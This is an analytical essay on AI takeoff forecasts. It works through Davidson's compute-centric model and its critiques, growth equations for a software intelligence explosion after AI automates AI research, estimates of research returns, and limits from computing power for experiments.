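In the simplest calculation in Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, AI does none of the research. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first, because the largest training run can use a growing share of the world's AI chips. When that share reaches its limit, growth slows to about 2.5-fold a year and has to come from more chips, better chips and better algorithms. At these rates, it takes about eight years to cross a 10,000-fold gap. In a more careful simulation with further bottlenecks, it takes twelve.

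Research in this model has diminishing returns, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the one before. A fixed number of researchers would make slower and slower progress, but chips and algorithms improved steadily in the past because the research effort behind them kept growing. Davidson used historical data to estimate these returns and found them much better for chips than for algorithms. The returns on algorithms matter even more once AI does all the research.

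AI adds to research effort by taking over tasks. If it does half of them, the people who did those tasks can move to the other half and double the work done on each remaining task, so output at least doubles. There may also be far more AIs than there ever were researchers, but extra work on the automated half helps less and less because the human half limits total output. Davidson guessed that the total gain would be at most eightfold. In general, if AI does a share *x* of the tasks, his formula gives a gain of at least 1/(1 − *x*) and at most the cube of that. Automating 20% of research therefore multiplies its output by between 1.25 and about 2, and automating 75% multiplies it by between 4 and 64.

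More thinking alone doesn't speed up all research, because chip research also needs equipment and algorithm research needs computers for experiments. Even with both limits included in Davidson's model, automation along the way cuts the time from 20% to 100% automation to five years, down from twelve.

As a simplified example, suppose that people working without AI could increase effective compute tenfold every year (an illustrative rate). At that pace, they would close a 10,000-fold gap in four years. Now suppose that AI does 20% of the research at the start and that each tenfold increase lets it do another 20%. If the research speed-up is the minimum in Davidson's formula, progress is 1.25 times as fast at the start, twice as fast when AI does half the research and ten times as fast when it does 90%.

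| Share of research AI can do | Time at a constant pace | Time with the growing speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | 12 months | 8.4 months |
| 40% to 60% | 12 months | 6.0 months |
| 60% to 80% | 12 months | 3.6 months |
| 80% to 100% | 12 months | 1.2 months |
| Total | 48 months | 19.2 months |

Crossing the gap now takes about a year and seven months, and the first tenfold increase takes nearly half of that. The example has no sudden jumps, but someone who judged the pace from the first tenfold increase would expect the remaining three to take about two years, and they take eleven months. The example overstates AI's effect in one respect, because speeding up research doesn't give investors more money or build factories. If research accounted for only half of the original growth and the other half continued at its old pace, crossing the gap would take a little over two years.

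Davidson checked his result with a similar toy calculation. In it, the crossing from 20% to 100% is 2.5 times as fast as it would be without automation, close to what he found in the full simulation.

### The three-year median and its spread

The five-year figure uses Davidson's best guess for every input. Since he was unsure of nearly all of them, he also ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each input at random from a range. He discarded draws which implied that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of R&D. This removed many of the larger gaps and lowered the median gap to about 2,000-fold, which shortened the median takeoff to four years. The median fell by another year because research may be easier to automate than other work. By the time AI can do 20% of the tasks in the economy, it might already be doing 40% of R&D.

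The table gives the years from 20% to 100% automation, assuming that full automation comes by 2100. It also includes Davidson's estimates after he adjusted the results by eye for what the model leaves out.

| Percentile | Whole economy: model | Whole economy: Davidson | Software and hardware R&D: model | Software and hardware R&D: Davidson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.6 | 1 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 | 2 |
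| 50th | 2.9 | 3 | 4.3 | 5 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 | 9.6 | 12 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 | 14.6 | 25 |

In the model, takeoff has a 10% chance of lasting less than ten months and a 10% chance of lasting more than twelve years. Davidson's own range is wider, because he thought the model underweighted sudden jumps and he expected delays that it leaves out, such as gathering data and moving workers to new tasks.

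He then varied one input at a time to see how much each affected the result. The compute needed for AGI mattered most, followed by the size of the gap, then how much extra progress a doubling of research effort brings when more people work at once, and then the returns to software research. The result also depended on how easily AI can automate research compared with other work, and on how much the remaining human tasks limit progress.

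If AGI is easier to build, takeoff is faster as well as sooner. If AGI is not far beyond existing systems, the gap between 20% and 100% automation can't be very large. The largest training run will also be using only a small share of the world's chips when takeoff starts, so a developer can cross much of the gap by buying more chips. When Davidson lowered the median requirement for AGI from 10³⁶ operations to about 10³¹, the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years.

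Davidson concluded more broadly in the Open Philanthropy report that a very slow takeoff requires AGI to be very hard to build. If AI well short of AGI could produce tens of trillions of dollars a year, investors would spend heavily on larger systems, and the AI itself would speed up research. Developers would then reach AGI within about ten years, unless it needs an extreme amount of compute. The profits that led Christiano to expect weaker AI first also shorten the time between weaker AI and AGI in Davidson's model.

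Davidson's forecast falls near the line between slow and fast takeoff by Christiano's test. *Takeoff speeds report* compares each doubling time of world output with the next. Christiano's best guess was that each would be about half as long as the one before. Davidson expected a couple to be only a third or a quarter as long as the one before, and he counted a quarter or less as fast. The steepest fall in his table of world output over the past seven thousand years was to a little over a third.

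### From full automation to superintelligence

The three-year figure covers the period before full automation. It includes the effects of AI that does part of the research, but it ends when AI could do everything, so it is not a forecast of what happens afterwards.

Davidson separately guessed that it would probably take less than a year to go from AGI to superintelligence, by which he meant AI that very significantly surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Scott Alexander, who wrote a popular account of the report, summarised the forecast as about three years from 20% to 100% and significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. This matches the report, except that Alexander wrote of AI doing 20% of *jobs* and Davidson counts tasks. AI could do a fifth of the work in every job without being able to do any whole job.

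Davidson expected less than a year mainly because so much research labour would suddenly be available. He guessed that about 20,000 good researchers were working on AI software and that its efficiency doubled every two years or so, which means each doubling took about 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AGI exists, diminishing returns might make a doubling 100 times harder, so that it takes four million researcher-years. But a developer able to train AGI could perhaps run 100 million copies of it as researchers, which would do that much work in about two weeks.

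The estimate assumes that 100 million researchers can usefully work at once. Davidson acknowledged that progress might have to wait for expensive experiments or months-long training runs, and that software might have become much harder to improve. He still expected superintelligence within a year, unless people deliberately slowed down. He had spent much less effort on this forecast, though, and his thousands of simulations covered only the time up to full automation.

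### Disputes about the inputs

The compute needed for AGI affects the result most, so the comparison with the brain is an obvious target for criticism. A reviewer of Davidson's draft, whose comments appear in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, distrusted the comparison. The reviewer noted that artificial networks are less noisy and faster than brains, and would not have been surprised if they could match a brain with 1% as many connections as the cortex. That would put AGI within a factor of ten of the systems that existed at the time.

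Alexander looked back at the Bio Anchors estimate in February 2026, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, and judged its premises impressively accurate but its conclusion about twenty years too late. AGI has not arrived yet, so he was presumably comparing the conclusion with newer forecasts, but the premises can already be checked. In a passage quoted by a commenter under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, he credits Cotra and Davidson with coming close on spending and on operations per dollar. They were badly wrong about algorithms, which improved by 200% a year instead of the 30% they had assumed. Over five years, that is the difference between a 240-fold gain and a gain of less than fourfold.

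Cotra had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. Davidson knew that most measurements in particular fields showed faster progress, but he followed her in assuming that algorithms for training AGI would improve more slowly. He called the assumption conservative, and warned that a more aggressive one would bring AGI forward by two to five years and make takeoff faster. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three recent estimates that the compute language models need for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, compared with Davidson's figure of two and a half years.

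*Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts newer data into Davidson's model, raising the growth of effective compute from two and a half times a year to about twelvefold. In a rough calculation that assumes no help from AI and starts from the largest run of 2022, effective compute reaches 10³⁶ operations in about 2051 at the slower rate and about 2033 at the faster one. Crossing the 10,000-fold gap takes ten years at the slower rate and under four at the faster one. The faster rate therefore shortens takeoff by about six years and brings the date forward by about 18.

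Multiplying computing power by the efficiency of algorithms may also be the wrong way to combine them. The reviewer compared two language model designs, the LSTM and the transformer that replaced it. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run, so measurements on small systems understate how much a better design will help on large ones. The reviewer calculated that as training runs grew from their size at the time to Davidson's 10³⁶ operations, a single improvement of this kind would become worth about 150 times more than the model allows, and three would become worth several million times more.

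The reviewer's strongest criticism, which points towards a slower takeoff, concerned the gap between the paid work that is easiest for AI and the paid work that is hardest. AI had already gone from beginner to champion at Go while remaining useless at most jobs, so the compute it needed to do this is weak evidence of the gap's size. The reviewer compared human abilities to a landscape that AI gradually floods, an image from the roboticist Hans Moravec. The gap is the height of the highest peak above the lowest valley, and evidence from a single hill gives only a minimum. Averaging several minimums, as Davidson seemed to do, makes the gap too small.

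Davidson accepted part of this. *Takeoff speeds report* includes Moravec's landscape and treats the evidence from brains and from single fields as "low-end" estimates. His best guess for the gap remained 10,000. The reviewer's argument makes a larger gap more likely but doesn't give a better estimate of its size.

Other readers thought Davidson's dates were too early. Kannegieter gave him a review with five arguments for a later median, and published it with his encouragement. Algorithms have since improved much faster than Davidson assumed, which makes a later date harder to defend. But this doesn't resolve objections about how quickly AI can take over real work.

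### Disputes about the structure

One critic examined the code for the model's online version and found that raising the compute needed for the hardest tasks can, oddly, lower the compute needed for the easiest. The user enters the compute needed for AGI and the size of the gap between that and the compute needed for 20% of tasks, and the program uses these two numbers to calculate the requirement for the easiest tasks. If a user raises the AGI requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³⁹ operations but keeps the requirement for 20% of tasks at 10³², the program reduces the compute needed for the easiest 5% of tasks about twelvefold, and investors start rapidly increasing their spending about two and a half years earlier.

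Davidson's defence was that if tasks above the 20% mark are close together in difficulty, those below it should be too. This is sensible as a general tendency, but learning only that the hardest tasks are harder than expected gives no reason to think the easy ones are easier than expected.

The critic had a larger complaint about the economics. Davidson reported that, if the compute needed for AGI stays fixed, a slower takeoff brings AGI sooner, because a wider gap means AI becomes useful for research earlier and has longer to speed up progress. The model gives this result when the gap is widened and every other input is left alone. In reality, whatever slows takeoff may also delay AGI. If AI is hard to fit into real work, human labour stays scarce for longer and research suffers too. AGI arrived later in the model when the critic widened the gap, tightened the bottlenecks in research and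 stopped developers from making up for smaller training runs by giving AI more time to think.

New kinds of work cause a similar problem, because the model uses a fixed list of tasks and automation may create jobs that AI can't yet do. Davidson suggested assuming tighter bottlenecks and including the new tasks when estimating the compute that AGI needs. The critic pointed out that this estimate would then depend on when AGI arrives, which the model is meant to calculate, since a later date leaves more time for new tasks to appear. These objections seem to me to rule out reading the outputs as precise forecasts, but they don't refute the basic feedback, in which AI that does more of the research speeds it up unless something else holds it back.

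Davidson's model leaves out the delay between inventing something and using it. The reviewer in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* noted that if fitting a new AI into the work always takes at least a few months, the growth curve must bend away from the vertical. Davidson partly allowed for this by assuming a smaller gap, and he expected only short delays in AI research and chip production, where there are no customers to persuade and fewer regulations. His argument is plausible for research inside an AI company but much weaker for the rest of the economy.

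The model also can't represent a jump from a new idea. The reviewer's example was "chain of thought", in which a language model writes out its reasoning before it answers. This changes how the system works on a problem, which is hard to express as a saving in compute. The reviewer thought another trick like it might bring full automation within a few years, and so expected takeoff to be faster and sooner than Davidson did. If no such trick appeared, the reviewer expected takeoff to be slower, because of the larger gap.

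Davidson's model assumes that AI improves continuously as research effort grows. He found the specific arguments for a sudden jump unconvincing, but in the Open Philanthropy report he gave about a 6% chance to a jump near the human level equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Mostly for this reason, he added about ten percentage points to his probability of a takeoff shorter than a year. Someone who shares Yudkowsky's view would say that the entire disagreement is about the possibility of a jump, which Davidson covers only with this small adjustment. The model shows how fast takeoff could be without a jump, but gives no evidence about whether one will happen.

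### A forecast from 2023

The model's median date for AI that could do all cognitive tasks was 2043, ten years earlier than in Bio Anchors, with a 10% chance of such AI before 2030. These estimates date from 2023. Both they and the three-year median for going from 20% to 100% automation depend on Davidson's assumption of slow progress in algorithms.

The reviewer had wanted a way to test the model, for example by starting it in 2012 and comparing its output with what happened over the next ten years, or by finding surprising predictions that people could check by about 2027. The record on spending, chips and algorithms partly tests the inputs, but it doesn't test the 10,000-fold gap or how much research speeds up when AI does most of it.

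Davidson's later work focuses on the period after full automation. In 2025 he and a co-author, Eth, argued that AI that had taken over AI R&D could plausibly cause an intelligence explosion by improving its own software. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* develops that argument with a more detailed model of software progress. It leaves out new chips, rising spending and partial automation, which take up most of the 2023 model, and relies heavily on estimates of research returns that other researchers published in 2024.

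## The feedback loop after AI takes over all AI research

Once a company's AIs do all of its research, any improvement to its software also gives it more researchers, because the same chips can run more AIs. But the problems also get harder, because researchers solve the easy ones first. Progress speeds up if the number of researchers grows fast enough to make up for the added difficulty, and slows down otherwise.

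A large acceleration of this kind is called a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves algorithms, data and code without more or better chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion* (2025), by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought, describes this loop and two others, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI builds more of them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues, focuses on software because that loop is so short. A company can put a better AI to work on research almost immediately, while a better chip usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

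### The growth equation

Economists already had an equation for research that gets harder as it goes on. Charles Jones published it in 1995 to describe technology in the economy as a whole. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord is one of several people who have applied it to AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes it as

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

Here A is the efficiency of the software, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. L is the number of researchers, and δ (delta) is a constant for how productive each of them is.

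The exponent λ (lambda) accounts for duplicated effort. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. At 0.75 they make only about 1.7 times as much, because some do the same work and all have to coordinate. The exponent β (beta) accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β were 0, a fixed staff would improve the software by the same percentage every year. At 0.5, that percentage falls by about 30% each time efficiency doubles. Jones thought technology had nevertheless kept growing exponentially because better technology allowed the population to grow, which supplied more researchers.

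Once AI does all the research, L no longer depends on population. It is the computing power C that the company gives to research, multiplied by A, since software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Replacing L with C · A gives

dA/dt = δ · C^λ · A^(1+λ−β)

and dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, which is the pace of progress:

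g = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

The software loop gets no extra chips, so C stays fixed and only the last term changes. Each doubling of efficiency multiplies the pace by 2^λ, because the staff has doubled, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining ideas are harder to find. Progress accelerates if λ is larger than β.

Most people who work on this use the ratio λ/β, which they call the returns to research effort, or r. It is the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, and progress accelerates when it exceeds 1. For example, if r is 1.5 and we ignore duplicated work, doubling cumulative effort makes the company's software 2.8 times as efficient, which gives it 2.8 times as many AI researchers. The next doubling takes twice as much work as the last, but with 2.8 times as many researchers, it finishes sooner. If r is 0.8, the next doubling takes longer, because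 there are only 1.7 times as many researchers to do twice the work.

Ord instead uses r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. The ratio and this exponent both cross 1 where λ equals β, but elsewhere they usually differ. With λ at 0.75 and β at 0.5, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's exponent is 1.25. From here on, r means the ratio.

If A in the equation measures how efficiently an AI runs, then growth in A makes the AI researchers more numerous but no more intelligent. This is slightly different from what Good described, which was machines designing cleverer machines. Ord calls the growth in numbers a labour explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because the AIs could also spend their time making themselves more intelligent, and the best course would presumably include some of both.

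### A case in numbers

The growth rate g depends on A, and A grows at the rate g, so g itself grows at the rate (λ − β) · g. From this one can work out how long it takes for the pace of progress to rise *n*-fold:

time = (1 − 1/*n*) / ((λ − β) · g)

where g is the growth rate at the start. Take λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, and suppose that efficiency is growing tenfold a year when AI takes over, which makes g about 2.3. All three values are illustrative. The pace is ten times as fast after 0.9 / (0.25 × 2.3), or about 1.6 years.

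| Pace, compared with the start | Months since full automation | Efficiency, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 10 | 16 times |
| 5 times | 17 | 625 times |
| 10 times | 19 | 10,000 times |
| 100 times | 20.6 | 100 million times |
| No limit | 20.8 | No limit |

The pace takes ten months to double for the first time, but by month nineteen the company makes as much progress every five weeks as it originally made in a year. In the last row, the curve becomes a vertical line, as it did in year sixteen of the earlier example of world output.

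With a lower λ of 0.4 and everything else unchanged, r is 0.8. The pace then falls from the first day and halves after a little over four years. People usually describe this as the loop "fizzling out", but efficiency still rises about a thousandfold while the pace is halving. At a constant tenfold a year, the company would have gained about 22,000-fold over the same period.

Both cases start from the pace of research before AI took over. The starting pace may well be much higher, because the number of researchers could jump when AIs can do the whole job. Chan and colleagues estimate this number from the amount of text that AI systems produce while they work. OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models produced about half a million tokens in a run of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's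 working day. Dividing the two gives 20 million researchers. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error either way, for a range of 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of human researchers at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that an AI with expert ability would cost about as much to run as existing ones.

A jump like this makes r less decisive than it seems. Suppose that full automation immediately makes progress ten times as fast, and that progress then slows, with λ at 0.4 and β at 0.5. The pace takes about five months to halve, and efficiency rises a thousandfold in that time. An outside observer would probably call that an explosion, even though r never exceeded 1.

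### Estimating r from the past

No company has yet run its research without people, so the estimates of r come from years when people did it. If effort and efficiency have both grown steadily, r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of effort.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill tried this for the research group Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). They looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, the fields for which they had estimates of software progress. They measured effort by counting published papers, using the subject labels in OpenAlex, a database of research publications. They then fitted Jones's equation to the data with Bayesian statistics, which give a range of plausible values as well as a best guess.

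Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with the highest for language models. Only the language model estimate has a 90% interval entirely above 1, from 1.07 to 3.21, according to Chan and colleagues. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, are consistent with either an explosion or rapid fading.

Ho and Whitfill trust these numbers less than many of the people who cite them do. Counting papers in one field misses ideas that came from another. The transformer, for example, uses "residual connections", which owe a lot to computer vision. Including computer vision papers in the count would mostly add papers that have nothing to do with language models. Ho and Whitfill also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant, although reasoning models may have increased it.

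Ho and Whitfill made a second estimate from OpenAI's own inputs between 2022 and 2025. The company's spending on computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models grew about threefold. They guess that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of research inputs. These figures give an r of about 0.96, almost exactly at the threshold. The estimate leaves out academic research, which OpenAI also draws on. Academic effort has probably grown more slowly, so including it would raise r.

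The second method also counts extra computing power as research effort, but the software loop doesn't get any. Ho and Whitfill make a simple correction for this by dividing all their estimates by three, which puts every one below 1. Whether the correction is right depends on to what extent research needs ever larger experiments.

Chan and colleagues list further reasons why estimates of r could be too high or too low. The historical data come from a period when computing power was growing very fast, which made improvements like the transformer more valuable. Some of the apparent progress in software may therefore be due to more chips, in which case r is lower than it seems. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training or in the tools around it, and including these would raise the estimates.

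They also point out a mismatch between what researchers have measured and what the equation needs. The estimates use training efficiency, or how little computing power it takes to train an AI to a given level, but the size of an AI workforce depends on how little it takes to run one. Better training gives the company a more capable AI for the same money, and nobody knows how many extra researchers that is worth. Chan and colleagues assume for simplicity that the effective number of researchers rises in proportion, but call the assumption questionable. It might be too cautious, since even a great many mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius. Ho and Whitfill make a similar point about GPT-2, a weak early language model, which would arguably have little impact on the world even in infinitely many copies.

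The equation may not hold at these speeds. Economists have tested it on economies where research and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, not on a workforce that grows a hundredfold. It puts no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once, so it implies that enough of them could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice, researchers would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries can only come after others.

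On balance, these estimates make an accelerating loop plausible, perhaps somewhat more likely than not if computing power for experiments isn't a serious constraint. They can't show much more than that, because the threshold lies inside most of the intervals, and a routine choice such as whether to count papers or OpenAI's staff moves the estimate from one side to the other. Ho and Whitfill concluded that little more could be learned from the existing data. They proposed experiments instead, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets to see how much the budget affects what they invent.

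### From r to a forecast

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to calculate how long it would take for the pace of progress to increase tenfold. Ho and Whitfill's central values, averaged over the three fields, are λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency then multiplies the pace by 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The pace is ten times as high after about eight and a half doublings, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, based on a recent estimate of how fast training efficiency doubles. The nine doublings take about 17 months in total.

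By then, a year of progress at today's pace takes about five weeks. (The continuous formula gives 15 months for the same inputs, mainly because the pace is already rising during the first doubling.) These results hold only if r stays constant and nothing else slows progress, such as a shortage of data or computing power, long training runs, or tasks that AI can't do.

The calculation is cautious in leaving out the jump in the number of researchers and starting from today's pace. Its λ of 1.40 looks less cautious, because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. In Jones's model, as Ord describes it, λ can't exceed 1, because extra researchers get in one another's way. The average may well be too high. This matters because r determines only whether progress accelerates, while how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between λ and β. With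 λ at 0.7 and β at 0.5, r is still 1.4, but the formula gives about two and a half years for a tenfold pace instead of 15 months. The ratio r is much easier to infer from steady past growth than either exponent is, so the 1.5 years is much less certain than the claim that r is above 1, which is itself uncertain.

The Forethought paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, estimates how much progress the loop would produce before it ended. Their model combines the initial jump in pace, the value of r, and the distance between the software of the time and the best software possible. As the software gets closer to that limit, r falls and the explosion ends. They guess that the loop has about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten. A year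 of AI progress here means a year of total progress at recent rates, including the contributions of better chips and bigger budgets as well as better software.

So even researchers who take the loop very seriously expect a limited burst, far short of the infinity at the bottom of the table. Three years of progress in one year would still be drastic. At recent rates, three years separate a chatbot that makes mistakes in short programs from a system that writes most of the code at the company that built it.

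Davidson and his co-author Daniel Eth also co-wrote the paper by Chan and colleagues, whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior people at OpenAI and Anthropic. The two forecasts share authors and use the same kind of equation, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The author list does show that prominent researchers now take seriously an idea once associated with a few blogs.

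### Whether the curve goes vertical

In Jones's equation, with AI as the workforce, any growth faster than exponential becomes infinite within a finite time. Ord argues that this is a peculiarity of the equation, and that real growth could keep accelerating without ever becoming infinite.

In the worked case, each doubling of efficiency takes about 84% as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings would take a finite total time. If instead the first doubling took a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on, the doublings would still get quicker without end, and growth would still overtake every exponential. But the total time would have no limit, so there would be no date by which infinitely many doublings had happened. The first 31 doublings would take about four years, and the first 12,367 would take about ten.

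Growth of this kind roughly follows dA/dt = A · log A. Ord thinks it could arise if each of A researchers contributes in proportion to log A, because they learn a little from one another's work. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form to the hyperbolic one because he found it hard to explain how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Ord admits that only a narrow range of equations has this property, and that growth could easily fall outside that range if ideas get harder to find.

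Ord's stronger argument is about how long each cycle of the loop takes. Jones's equation assumes that every tiny gain in efficiency feeds back into research immediately, like continuously compounding interest. In practice, people or AIs have to design, train, test and deploy a better AI before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. If it can't fall below some minimum, only a finite number of cycles fit into any finite period, and each can add only a finite amount, so the curve never becomes vertical, however large the gains.

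Growth can be extremely fast even if it never becomes a vertical line. Suppose each cycle takes three months and multiplies efficiency by the square of the previous cycle's factor, so that the first cycle doubles it, the second multiplies it by 4, the third by 16 and the fourth by 256. After one year, efficiency would have risen about 33,000-fold. After two, the multiple would have 77 digits, though something would certainly stop the process well before then.

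The growth curve becomes vertical only if the generation time approaches zero quickly enough that infinitely many cycles fit into a finite period. Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, described such a case in 1985. Suppose AIs do the research that makes computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Ord shows that when cycles shrink like this, even a fixed gain from each one would be enough to make the curve vertical.

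Eth and Davidson considered a version of this for software, in which each generation of AI shortens the time needed to train its successor, but they did not suggest that it could go on indefinitely. Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. Developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and improving the main training run of a language model takes months. An AI can take just seconds to revise its "scaffold", the program that gives it tools and instructions, but it would soon run out of improvements if it changed nothing else.

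Ord's argument implies that the shrinking doubling times Christiano forecasts would not by themselves show that growth is hyperbolic. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, growth would be faster than exponential but would never become infinite at a finite date, as hyperbolic growth does. Many people would still take those first three months for the start of a hyperbola.

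The delay makes much less difference to the first two years. If the pace in the worked case changes only every three months, when a new generation of AI starts work, it reaches eight times its original level in the eighth quarter and 25 times in the ninth. The continuous version reached ten times in month nineteen, so the delay pushes that point back by about five months.

If each cycle improves AI by about the same percentage, Ord expects growth to go through several phases. At first people do the research and progress is exponential. As AI takes over, cycles shorten from human timescales towards machine timescales, and growth is faster than exponential while they are getting shorter. Once they can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate than before. Finally it levels off as AI approaches some ceiling.

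Ord thinks this ceiling could be much lower than the limit of intelligence itself, where people often assume it would be. Growth could stop, for example, at the best that neural networks can do, or at the most an AI can learn from the available data. Two explosions might then end at quite different levels.

Even a quantity that did go to infinity might mean little. For example, the average time an AI works before making a mistake grows without limit as its accuracy approaches 100%, and becomes infinite once the AI stops making mistakes at that kind of task. The AI may still be poor at everything else. Similarly, an AI with unlimited efficiency would have all the computing power it could use, but might still do badly in fields where there is no clear way to check whether an answer is good.

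Ord also warns against inferring too much from estimates of r. They describe returns only over the measured range, but whether growth approaches a vertical asymptote depends on the whole curve, including the part nobody has reached. He would still treat a value above 1 as some evidence for an explosion. He suggests that companies could be required to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and later reinforcement learning. These times are much easier to measure than intelligence.

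Ord does not conclude that automated research is safe, because even if AI only made everything happen ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Common ground between the camps

Discontinuity theorists relied on this loop long before anyone had estimated r. Salamon (2011), writing for the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked, expected human-level AI to lead fairly rapidly to AI far beyond humanity as a whole. She said the case for this did not depend on any particular model of technological change, or on Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) continuing. In a chapter written with Salamon, Muehlhauser (2012) also saw a good chance that human-level AI would lead to vastly superhuman AI through an intelligence explosion, and did not assume that hardware determines the progress of software.

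Gradualists can accept the same loop because efficiency grows continuously in the equation. In the worked case, it passes through every value between 1 and 10,000, and an AI that is slightly worse at research always comes before one that is slightly better, as Christiano said it would. He made "slow takeoff" a familiar phrase, but his own illustration was steeper than recent estimates imply. If his doublings of twelve, six and three months are doublings of efficiency, λ − β would have to be 1, while the average in Chan and colleagues' 2026 paper, which warns of an intelligence explosion, is 0.39.

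Some of the old arguments between the camps can also be expressed in terms of the equation. When Yudkowsky answered the objection that each further improvement might take exponentially more effort, he was in effect arguing that β is small. The threshold in his nuclear pile analogy resembles the one at r = 1.

But crossing that threshold need not look sudden. If λ exceeds β by only 0.01 and efficiency starts at tenfold growth a year, the pace takes 39 years to rise tenfold. A chain reaction just past its threshold can grow quickly because a generation of neutrons lasts a tiny fraction of a second. The pile in the earlier example ran for 10,000 generations, which would take 2,500 years at three months each. For sudden growth, an AI company would have to gain far more per generation than a pile barely past its threshold, or shorten its generations enormously. Yudkowsky may think it will do one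 or both, but crossing the threshold isn't enough to show that it will.

The equation also can't settle the two camps' main disagreement, because it applies only from the day AI does all the research. The company could reach that day after ten years of AI doing a growing share of the work, or after one unexpected discovery. The starting values and the chance that anyone was ready would differ greatly between these two cases, but the same equation could describe growth from that day on in both.

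## What could limit the acceleration

The growth equation includes only labour as an input to AI research. A company also needs chips for experiments and data for training, has to wait for training runs to finish, and may still need people to do part of the work. Multiplying its AI workforce by a hundred doesn't multiply its chips, data or human staff by a hundred, or make training runs a hundred times faster. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Eth and Davidson, describes sceptics who doubt that progress will become extremely fast even after AI can do all the research, because the research will then have to wait for hardware.

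### Computing power for experiments

A researcher with an idea for a better algorithm usually has to train a model to find out whether it works. Suppose AI multiplies a company's research labour by 100 while its stock of chips stays the same. Each researcher then has a hundredth as much computing power as before. This may not matter much if researchers can use the extra thinking to discard bad ideas before testing them and to design small experiments that reveal as much as large ones. But if every idea needs a test on a model nearly as large as the company's best, most of the new researchers will be waiting for chips.

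Economists describe this difference with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can stand in for another. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write research effort as

F = [γ · K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) · L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is computing power for research, L is research labour, and γ (gamma) is the weight on computing power. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ · L^(1−γ). The table shows what extra labour achieves if K stays fixed, γ is one half and effort starts at 1.

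| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with 10,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 |
| 1 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

When σ is 0.5, no amount of labour can raise effort above 2. Any σ below 1 produces a similar ceiling, so the feedback loop accelerates without limit only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because even a fixed human staff would then produce an explosion. When σ is above 1, the condition for unlimited acceleration is that r, the returns to research effort, exceeds 1. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. Ho and Whitfill's division by three fits this case if computing power carries two-thirds of the weight.

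To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, 27 company-years in all. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. The more companies increased computing power per employee in response, the more easily one input could presumably replace the other. By this measure σ was 2.58, which would allow an intelligence explosion.

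They then tried a version in which research needs near-frontier experiments. They calculated the number of these experiments by dividing a company's research computing power by the computing power it uses to train its main models. Computing power got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on computing power, which suggests that they couldn't easily use labour instead. The estimate of σ fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

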